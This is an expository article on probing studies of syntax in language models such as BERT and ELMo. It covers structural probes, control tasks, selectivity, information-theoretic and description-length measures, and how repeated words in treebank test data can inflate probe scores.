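# Confounds in probing studies: how test data can let a probe succeed when the language model has not learned the structure

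## What a probe is and what its score can mean

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds in its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A researcher feeds text to a trained network, records these numbers, and then trains a second, much smaller model, called the probe, to predict some property of the text from them alone. In research on language, the property is usually grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, which noun is the subject of a verb, or how all the words in a sentence relate to one another grammatically. When the probe does well on sentences outside its training data, researchers commonly conclude that the network has learned the property.

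A high probe score alone does not show that a language model has learned the structure. In most English sentences, the subject comes shortly before its verb. A probe could score about as well on a network that had learned only this word-order pattern as on one that had learned what a subject is. Telling the two apart requires specially chosen sentences, but the best-known results on syntax come from ordinary newspaper text.

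The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied networks that classify images. The paper compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe has adjustable parts of its own, but it must never change what it measures. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces the same idea in language research to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors.

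### From words to vectors

A language model is a network trained to predict words from other words. GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and most probing studies of syntax have used, was trained to fill in blanked-out words. Such a model first splits the text into words or pieces of words and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each. At first, the word *store* has the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to a word's vector a weighted mixture of information from other words, and another step transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector for *store* depends on the sentence around it.

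A word's representation at a given layer is the vector that the model computes for the word at that layer. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions of BERT, has 12 layers, and each representation has 768 numbers. In BERT-large, each representation has 1,024 numbers.

Nobody shows the model a grammatical analysis during this training, but there is reason to expect that it might develop one. John Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. This sentence contains the string *the store was out of food*, which on its own would describe a store with no food. The next sentence is more likely to say that the chef stocked up on ingredients and returned to the restaurant than that the chef found nothing there and tried another store. Connecting *was* with *chef* helps the model predict this.

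### Treebanks and dependency trees

A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject. In a dependency analysis, every word except one depends on exactly one other word, so a sentence of *n* words has *n* − 1 links, which form a tree. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. In Hewitt's example, *chef* is one link away from *was*, while *store* is four links away (through *to*, *went* and *chef*), even though *store* and *was* are adjacent in the sentence.

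Training a probe for such links requires sentences labelled with the correct answers. These come from a treebank, a corpus in which people, or software whose output has been checked, have marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. The standard treebank for English is the Penn Treebank. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes it as a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English, more than half of which have a basic syntactic analysis. Software drafted each analysis and human annotators corrected it. The annotators marked phrases, not links between single words, so probing researchers use a fixed set of rules to convert the annotations into dependency trees.

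In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) count about 800,000 links in the usual training portion of the treebank's *Wall Street Journal* articles, 33,686 in the tuning portion and 47,332 in the final test portion. A probe is thus trained on a great many correct answers before anyone tests it, so it is fair to ask how much of its success is due to the language model.

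### Training and testing

To train and test a probe, the researcher freezes the language model, runs the treebank's sentences through it, and stores the representations from one layer. The treebank supplies the correct label for each representation or pair of representations. The probe trains on these labeled examples until its predictions on the tuning portion stop improving, and the researcher then scores it on test sentences that played no part in training. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the network the property is easiest to read.

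Belinkov writes this down in a notation that makes a quiet assumption visible. Call the original model $f$, its representation of an input $x$ at layer $l$ $f_l(x)$, and the probe $g$, which maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted property $\hat{z}$. The model was trained on one dataset, $\mathcal{D}_O$, and the probe is trained and tested on another, $\mathcal{D}_P$. The number that ends up in the paper is then

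$$\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P),$$

a function of four things. Readers tend to take it as a fact about $f$.

### The structural probe

Many probes label one word at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used distances between word vectors to test whether representations contain whole trees. The number of links between every two words of a sentence determines its tree, because the words one link apart are exactly the ones that are directly linked. So if some measure of distance between the vectors reproduced these counts, the vectors would contain the tree.

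Distance between the full vectors is unlikely to do this, since a representation has to hold much besides syntax. Hewitt and Manning therefore let the probe pick out the relevant part of the space with a linear map. This is a matrix $B$ that turns a representation $h$ of $m$ numbers into a vector $Bh$ of $k$ numbers. The squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ under this map is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big).$$

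In words: subtract one representation from the other, multiply the difference by $B$, square every entry of the result and add the squares up. The entries of $B$ are all that the probe learns. Training looks for the $B$ that minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\Big|,$$

where $d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j)$ is the number of links between the two words in the treebank's tree for sentence $\ell$, and $|s_\ell|$ is the length of that sentence in words. The inner sum adds up the errors over all pairs of words. The division keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

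Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better in practice than unsquared distance, and left the reason open. Geometry partly explains it. A tree can be laid out so that every link has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word lies one unit from the word it hangs from, along the direction of their link. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two words is then exactly the number of links between them. Unsquared distances cannot match these counts once a word has three neighbours in the tree, because that word would have to lie halfway between every pair of those neighbours, and no such point exists.

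Hewitt and Manning chose a linear map because it is a weak probe. They remark that a deep network would almost certainly parse better but would test a much looser claim than theirs, which requires the same map to work for all pairs of words in all sentences. Even so, the map has many parameters. In the main experiments $B$ was square, which for BERT-large means about a million of them. When they tried smaller values of $k$, the number of dimensions $B$ maps to, accuracy stopped rising once $k$ reached 64 or 128, so the information the probe reads, whether or not it is syntax, takes up a small part of the space.

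For a new sentence, the trained probe computes a squared distance between every pair of words. A standard algorithm turns these distances into a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words without forming a loop and with the smallest possible total distance. The algorithm links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that already has a path between them.

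The score is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the share of a sentence's true dependency links that the probe recovers, ignoring direction and type. For a whole test set, it is the total number of recovered links divided by the total number of true links, excluding punctuation.

Take *The dog near the cats barks*. It has six words and five true links: *The–dog*, *dog–near*, *near–cats*, *the–cats* and *dog–barks*. Suppose that a probe gives the following squared distances, invented for illustration, with all other pairs above 2:

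| Pair | Squared distance | Enters the predicted tree? | True link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The–dog* | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| *the–cats* | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| *dog–near* | 1.1 | yes | yes |
| *near–cats* | 1.2 | yes | yes |
| *cats–barks* | 1.4 | yes | no |
| *dog–barks* | 1.7 | no, a path already exists | yes |

Four of the five true links are in the predicted tree, so UUAS is 4/5, or 0.80. The probe's one mistake is to link the verb to *cats*, which is an attractor, a noun that stands near a verb without being its subject. This mistake gets the subject wrong, but it lowers the score only as much as a misplaced *the* would. A method that links every word to the next one, without analyzing the sentence, recovers *The–dog*, *dog–near* and *the–cats*, and scores 0.60.

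### The 2019 results

Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to BERT and to ELMo, a slightly older model that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. They compared the results with baselines, which are methods or representations they assumed to lack the property being tested. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between true and predicted distances across all pairs of words, not only the linked ones.

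| Representation | What it contains | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour chain | no vectors; every word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | word vectors built from spelling, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Decaying average | layer-0 vectors of the sentence, nearer words weighted more | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Random network | layer-0 vectors after an untrained layer of ELMo's size | 59.8 | 0.73 |
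| ELMo, layer 1 | trained model | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | trained model | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | trained model | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | trained model | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The first row shows that nearly half of all links in this test set join neighbouring words, so a UUAS of 50 is almost no evidence that the language model has learned the structure. The second row shows that the probe does far worse than the blind chain, which links each word to the next, when it is given only the identity of the words. The probe therefore cannot simply learn to parse from any informative vector.

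The random network shows that some of what a probe finds comes from the architecture rather than from training. Its contextual layer has learned nothing about English, yet a probe on that layer scores eleven points higher than the chain. Hewitt and Manning looked at the trees and found that their departures from the chain were mostly simple. Alain and Bengio had found a similar effect in a network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, its randomly set layers cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

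Trained models scored 17 to 23 points higher than the random network. Hewitt and Manning explained this gap by arguing that the geometry of the vectors implicitly contains entire syntax trees. Their explanation was supported by a companion probe that predicted a word's depth in its tree from the length of its mapped vector. With BERT-large, this probe identified the top word of a sentence's tree 90.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the best baseline.

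The finding has held up on other models. With the same kind of probe, Vigneaux and colleagues obtained peak scores (on the tuning portion) between 0.762 and 0.815 for five models, and BERT-base, the oldest, scored highest. They also probed a model that other researchers had trained on sentences with the words in random order, and its best score was 0.093. The probe and the 800,000 training links were the same as before, so a high score does require something from the language model. But shuffling destroys both word order and grammar, so the low score doesn't show which of the two the other models' scores depend on.

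Scores also vary with the test data. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports peak scores of only 0.56 to 0.67 for 13 models on the English Web Treebank. That is a different corpus with a different scheme for drawing the links, so the lower scores don't show that these models know less syntax than BERT.

### From score to knowledge

Probes for syntax usually succeed. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models and checked the outcomes of 147 studies that used probes. The probe recovered the syntactic information in 85% of them. They acknowledge that journals and conferences favour positive findings, which may account for part of this figure. But such a high success rate also raises the question of what result would have counted as a failure.

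Researchers have interpreted good scores in quite different ways. Belinkov notes that they have taken them to reflect the *quality* of the representation, the *readability* of the information in it, its *extractability*, and sometimes even how the model performs its own task. They often leave these terms undefined. He imagines an experiment that returns 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One can only tell by comparing the score with baselines as lower reference points and with human performance or a system built for the task as upper ones. Hewitt's essay is more careful than much of the later literature. He concedes that a probe does not show whether a model *learned* a property, only whether the model encodes it in a form that this probe can extract.

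Getting from the substitute back to the original question takes extra assumptions, and each can fail.

One assumption is that the probe did not do the learning itself. A flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn the task from them, or memorise which labels each word usually takes. Researchers now check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random. The structural probe is less likely to have done the learning, because it is a linear map and does poorly on context-free word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence.

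Another assumption is that the model uses what the probe finds. The probe is trained separately from the model, without regard to what the model was built to do. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on examples that all had the same value of some property, so that a model could gain nothing by tracking it. Probes could still recover the property. Attempts to intervene in the activations have given mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted a model's activations in the direction that a probe indicated, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects in number on sentences designed to test this. Elazar and colleagues erased what their probes had found, such as parts of speech. A high probe score for a property did not reliably mean that erasing it would make word prediction much worse. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in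 *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found that the syntactic probe scores of 32 models do not predict how well those models tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Even when the model does not use a property, the probe may still be right that the vectors contain it.

The test data can also make a score misleading. A score is evidence of syntax only if the right answers were hard to reach without syntax. Improving the probe does not solve this problem. Even a probe that cannot memorise anything can use whatever information the vectors hold, and word order and word class may be enough to place a large share of the links. Belinkov noted in 2021 that hardly anyone had studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect results. Graichen and colleagues count 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, and connect the drop with the criticism in his review.

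Researchers hope to find *acquired generalisation*, in which the model has learned a dependency from its own training and represents it even in sentences where simpler cues give the wrong answer. In *pattern extraction*, the probe succeeds by using regularities in the data that correlate with the right answer, even though the model has not learned the dependency. Such regularities are a confound, a second explanation of the result that the experiment's design does not rule out.

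Imagine a test set of 100 verbs, 95 of which have the nearest preceding noun as their subject, as in *The dog barks*. The other five do not, as in *The dog near the cats barks*. A probe could score 95% on vectors that mark only the nearest preceding noun, and it might also score 95% on vectors that represent subjects properly, with a little noise. The two kinds of vector differ on the five hard cases, but the average score hides this difference, and would still hide it in a larger test set with the same proportions. Testing only on hard cases would reveal the difference, but it is difficult to know in advance which cases are hard, because that depends on which shortcut one suspects.

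Kogkalidis and Wijnholds (2022), in *Discontinuous Constituency and BERT*, raise this suspicion about whole treebanks. They point out that several of the usual test treebanks, including the Penn Treebank, are context-free. This means that rules that build each phrase as one unbroken stretch of words can describe all their structures, so links between words can nest but never cross. They say this has the effect of "muddying the territory between probing for acquired syntactic generalization and arbitrating pattern extraction". They make the point in one sentence of their introduction and do not say which patterns a probe might be extracting. They then built Dutch test sentences with crossing dependencies, and their probes did far worse on these than on ordinary Dutch text. Whether the suspicion holds for English depends on which simpler explanations the Penn Treebank leaves open, and how many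 of BERT's 82.5 points each could account for.

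## Memorised words in probe training and test data

Many words can be assigned a grammatical category without seeing the rest of the sentence. *The* is almost always a determiner, and *from* is almost always a preposition. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that a program gets 89.9% of part-of-speech tags right in the Penn Treebank by giving each word its most frequent tag in the training sentences, without using context.

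A probe can imitate this program if the vectors let it tell words apart. It then takes only each word's identity from the language model and learns the labels from the treebank.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Zhang and Bowman wanted to know which kind of training teaches a network the most syntax. They compared language models, translation systems and others, all built as LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They added an untrained LSTM with random weights for comparison, and varied how many labelled sentences the probe could learn from. The figures below are tagging accuracies in percent.

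| Labelled sentences used | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

An untrained network comes within about three points of the best language model when the probe is trained on all the labelled data, but falls twenty points behind, and below the simple look-up, when the probe is trained on 1% of it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples memorises which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to name a word a few positions away from the one whose vector they received. The probes did better with vectors from the untrained network than with vectors from any trained one.

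They concluded that the trained networks' tagging scores depend on more than word identity, since their vectors reveal less about the neighbouring words but still yield better tags. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much of a trained network's score still depends on memorised words.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) directly measured how well a probe can memorise by giving it a control task that it could solve only by memory. They randomly assigned each distinct word a label from the real task's label set, and the word kept that label in every sentence. No language model can have learned these labels, because the researchers created them for the control task.

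The following example uses three tags and two short sentences, *The dog barks* and *The barks scare cats*.

| Word | True tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| *The* | determiner | verb |
| *dog* | noun | noun |
| *barks* | verb | determiner |
| *The* | determiner | verb |
| *barks* | noun | determiner |
| *scare* | verb | noun |
| *cats* | noun | verb |

The true tag of *barks* changes with the sentence, while its control tag stays the same. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes both get all seven true tags right, but one gets three control tags right and the other gets six. Their selectivities are 100 − 43 = 57 and 100 − 86 = 14. Both probes have the same tagging accuracy, but the second could have reached it while relying much less on the language model.

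Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. For each distinct word, they chose at random whether it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

They ran both tasks on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using Penn Treebank sentences. The simplest probes were linear for tagging and bilinear for edges. A bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix. The others were multilayer probes, small networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives percentages, and a mismatch of 0.1 is due to rounding.

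| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The multilayer probes are a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe at part-of-speech tagging, but over twenty points more accurate at predicting randomly assigned tags, which a probe can only memorise. The probe with one hidden layer is slightly better at predicting dependency edges drawn by random rules than those of English grammar.

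Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it mostly failed to help the multilayer probes. Shrinking the hidden layer did help. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the probe with one hidden layer still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Most of the larger probe's capacity was apparently not needed for tagging and left it room to memorise. Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had done.

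Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it. With an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

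### What a control score depends on

Accuracy on a control task shows how much a probe could memorise, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of how much the probe did memorise on the real task. This mistake is fairly harmless for tagging, because the look-up program shows that memorisation alone gets many tags right, but it can mislead badly for properties that depend on the sentence.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Pythia language models at 19 points during the models' training. Two of the tasks were to predict the length of a word's dependency link and the word's depth in the tree. Selectivity was negative on both tasks at every point in both models. Wang and colleagues explain that word identity is easy to read from the vectors, so a random label for each word is easier to predict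 than a property that varies from sentence to sentence. Selectivity on both tasks still rose steadily as the models trained, so the models were evidently becoming more informative about syntax.

The opposite problem arises when each word nearly always has the same real label. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*) and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for dictionary form. From the near-zero selectivity, they conclude that surface correlations produced most of the high accuracy on dictionary forms. But *walked* has the same dictionary form in practically every sentence, just as it has the same random label, so selectivity would be near zero even if a model had learned every dictionary form.

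Another problem is the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2. They used two ordinary probes and a third method that had no separate classifier. For the third method, they added a question about a word to the end of the sentence and trained a prefix, a string of artificial word vectors at the start of the input, to make GPT-2 answer with the right tag. They then repeated all three methods on a GPT-2 with random weights.

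| Method | Tags, trained | Control, trained | Selectivity | Tags, random | Control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

A probe's score on the control task depends on the vectors it reads as well as on the probe itself. Replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones lowered the multilayer probe's score by 24 points and prompting's by 67. To recall a word's label, a probe must identify the word from its vector, which is easier with some vectors than others.

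Prompting also ranks differently on the two checks. It is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by its score on the random network, because it does hardly better there than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%).

Random weights do not always make memorising harder. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe's control accuracy was higher on the untrained network (about 76%) than on ELMo's first contextual layer (71.2%). The term "random encoder" covers both their untrained network, which still received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, and Li and colleagues' GPT-2, which was reset entirely.

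### The information-theoretic objection

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction behind control tasks, between a representation encoding the structure and a probe learning the task. They argue that the two are the same if probing measures how much information a representation holds about a property.

Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. For a property $T$ and a representation $R$,

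$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains for someone who has the representation. A probe's errors give an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. So one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

The same reasoning leads to an awkward result. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$, and processing can lose information but never add any. The vectors therefore hold no more information about syntax than the sentence does. They also hold no less. Vectors of real numbers have so much room that two different sentences will practically never receive the same ones, so in principle one could work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. In symbols,

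$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S),$$

and since both ends are the same, all the terms are equal. The argument uses nothing that BERT learned. It holds just as well for an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about English and none about the model.

Few researchers who use probes would say they are looking for information in this sense. They hope to find that the model represents syntax in a form that is easy to use. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, but point out that "easy" needs a definition and that the number of layers in a probe is a poor one.

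They also object to the control tasks themselves. In a control task, *love* must be either always a noun or always a verb, which removes ambiguity from language and makes a look-up table the ideal solver. Choosing a probe for its selectivity therefore means choosing one that memorises poorly, although people who know a language have memorised many words. This is a fair point about language, but it is a weaker objection to how Hewitt and Liang use the tasks, because the probe does the memorising and the language model should not be credited with it.

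As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues keep the labels unchanged and degrade the representation. They replace BERT's vector for each word with a context-free vector from fastText and measure how many bits of information about the labels are lost. For English part-of-speech tags, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits per word. FastText leaves 0.39 bits and BERT leaves 0.23, so BERT's gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. With perfect probes it could never be negative, so the negative results show how far real probes are from perfect.

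BERT reduced uncertainty about the type of a dependency link, such as subject or object, more than fastText did in all eleven languages. The difference was 12.2% of the initial uncertainty in English and less elsewhere. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline, but this depends largely on comparing the difference with the initial uncertainty. FastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the English link types and BERT leaves 0.45, so context removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains when only the word's identity is known.

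Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed in theory and by experiment that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, so the two sides of the dispute over method disagreed less than they seemed to.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, defined "easy" in terms of description length. If a sender has the vectors and labels of a dataset and a receiver has only the vectors, the description length is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label.

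If the sender and receiver both have the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a label with probability 0.99 takes about a seventieth of a bit. But the receiver does not have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to send it. A probe that works only because it stores a long list of words takes many bits to send.

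Voita and Titov compute the price in two ways. The variational code sends the probe's weights, with less precision where precision matters less, and removes units that do not earn their cost. The online code never sends the probe. The sender transmits a first small batch of labels at full price, both sides train the same probe on it, and this probe then lowers the price of the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ batches, the first of which holds $n_1$ items, the total is

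$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $B_j$ is the $j$-th batch, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vector and the label of item $i$, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probability that the probe assigns to this label after training on all the earlier batches. A probe that needs a lot of data before it predicts well pays a high price for all the labels in the meantime. The online code thus builds in the comparison that Zhang and Bowman made by hand when they cut the probe's data to 1%.

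The online code was applied to ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers. Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, true tags (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Kilobits, true tags | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

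At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but encoding the random labels takes nearly twice as many bits. Voita and Titov repeated the layer-0 comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code also shows that the extra bits come from the larger probe that the random labels require. At layer 1, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random labels.

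Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. Probes for the types of dependency links scored 94.0% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 90.3% on a version of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors. Encoding the labels took 74 kilobits with the trained network, 106 with the random one, and 175 with the word vectors alone. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), however, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network than for ELMo's second layer (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), although the online code gave the expected order.

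Description length is a better measure than accuracy when the concern is that a probe memorises long lists. It protects much less against a short rule that happens to fit the data. The rule "the subject is the nearest noun before the verb" takes few bits to state, and if it holds for 95% of the verbs in a treebank, a probe that uses it will have a short description length.

### Repeated items in edge-probing datasets

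Memorising training words helps a probe only if those words also occur in the test set, however large the probe is. Hewitt and Liang note that, apart from lucky guesses, accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test words that also occur in the training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes models for how often a character occurs in a word. It does without control tasks because none of its test words appear in the probe's training data.

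The standard datasets offer no such protection. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, a format in which the probe receives the vectors of one or two stretches of text and has to label them or the relation between them. The datasets cover ten tasks, among them tagging, names, dependency links and coreference. For each one, Ray Choudhury and Kalra asked how many test items a program could solve from the training labels alone, under three heuristics:

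- Mem-Exact covers test items that also occur in the training data, always with one and the same label. If *Google* is always an organisation there, the program answers "organisation".
- Mem-Freq allows several labels per item and predicts from how often each one occurred.
- Mem-Uniform, meant as a weak baseline, ignores these frequencies and picks a label at random with equal chances.

| Dataset | Mem-Exact (%) | Mem-Freq (%) | Mem-Uniform (%) |
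|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, part-of-speech tags | 97.11 | 42.03 | 52.62 |
| Penn Treebank, type of dependency link | 62.17 | 12.50 | 51.81 |
| Penn Treebank, whether two words are linked | 68.04 | 17.37 | 47.75 |
| OntoNotes, names | 70.53 | 23.40 | 55.58 |
| OntoNotes, coreference | 36.55 | 16.64 | 26.51 |
| SemEval, relations between nouns | 3.35 | 0.11 | 3.3 |

The highest figure, 97.11%, is hard to accept as the share of test words that had only one tag in training. If it were correct, the look-up program of Zhang and Bowman, which uses the same treebank, should have scored well above 89.9%. The figure looks more like the share of test words that occur in the training data at all, with one tag or several. It is also odd that random guessing beats using frequencies on most of these datasets. The repetition is certainly large, but the exact percentages of "solved" items may be unreliable.

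Ray Choudhury and Kalra then scored the probes on the test sets with the Mem-Exact items removed. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, with copies that had entirely random weights. If a probe relies on memory, its score should fall without the familiar items. The relative fall was larger for the random networks in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as large in 8 of these. The table shows the scores of a multilayer probe on BERT and its random copy. The scores before filtering were calculated from the percentage drops in the paper.

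| Dataset | BERT / random, all items (%) | BERT / random, filtered (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, part-of-speech tags | 97.1 / 82.9 | 84.3 / 48.8 | 14 → 35 |
| Penn Treebank, type of dependency link | 93.1 / 65.2 | 86.9 / 44.1 | 28 → 43 |
| Penn Treebank, whether two words are linked | 90.1 / 82.2 | 86.7 / 80.1 | 8 → 7 |
| SemEval, relations between nouns | 65.5 / 26.1 | 65.0 / 26.0 | 39 → 39 |

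The gap widened for every dataset of tags, names and link types, and for phrase labels and semantic roles. It also widened for coreference, the eleventh case, but only after Ray Choudhury and Kalra rebalanced the test set, in which 78% of the answers had been "no".

Six datasets did not follow the pattern. The filter had little to remove in four of them, which cover relations between nouns, difficult pronouns, and two sets of fine-grained semantic properties. The other two test whether two words are linked at all, one using sentences from the Penn Treebank and the other from the English Web Treebank. The filter removed 68% and 42% of their items, respectively, but the gap still shrank slightly. Familiar word pairs evidently do not explain how a probe on a random network answers four out of five of these questions correctly.

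A linear probe did much worse on this task, scoring about 64% for BERT and 63% for its random copy on the filtered Penn Treebank items. This may be because Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the two words' vectors before passing the result to the probe. A linear probe can then only add up a separate score for each word, so it cannot check whether the two belong together.

### The probe or the data

There are two explanations for why Zhang and Bowman's trained and random networks get such similar scores. Hewitt and Liang, and later Voita and Titov, argue that the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself, so researchers should restrict it or penalise its complexity. Ray Choudhury and Kalra blame the test data, and argue that a simple probe scored by plain accuracy is enough once the repeated items are removed.

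These are largely two descriptions of the same fault. Memorising helps a probe only if it has room for a list of words and the test repeats those words, so using a smaller probe or filtering the test should reduce the problem. A smaller probe is still tested on many familiar words, though, and can label many of them correctly by memorising only the most frequent. Filtering removes most familiar words from the test but can leave it small and unrepresentative. Going by the published percentage, it shrinks the Penn Treebank's tagging test from 56,684 words to about 1,600, presumably mostly rare ones.

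Ray Choudhury and Kalra's conclusion that repetition largely explains the similar scores is also stronger than their evidence supports. In their results, BERT and its random copy were mostly far apart before filtering. Leaving coreference aside, the two scored within eight points of each other with the multilayer probe on only three datasets, two on whether words are linked and one on semantic properties. Filtering hardly changed the gap on any of these. They contrast their clear gaps with the narrow ones of Voita and Titov, whose random network kept ELMo's trained word vectors. Those vectors make it a much stronger baseline than a fully random network.

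Ray Choudhury and Kalra's case against description length has a similar weakness. They cite an approximation in which a simple probe's description length depends only on its number of parameters and the size of the dataset, and would therefore be the same for any two encoders. But Voita and Titov measured the description length of the trained probes and found it several times larger for random labels than for true ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their doubts to large datasets and say they are not criticising the method in general.

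Selecting test items can create a new shortcut. For a study of subject–verb agreement, Wang and colleagues kept only sentences with one to four attractors, which in this corpus are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ in number from the subject. These sentences should be the hard ones, but a program that saw only the last word before the verb correctly predicted the verb's number in 84.7% of the test sentences, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common number. This is probably because a plural noun just before the verb is a good sign in these sentences that the verb is singular.

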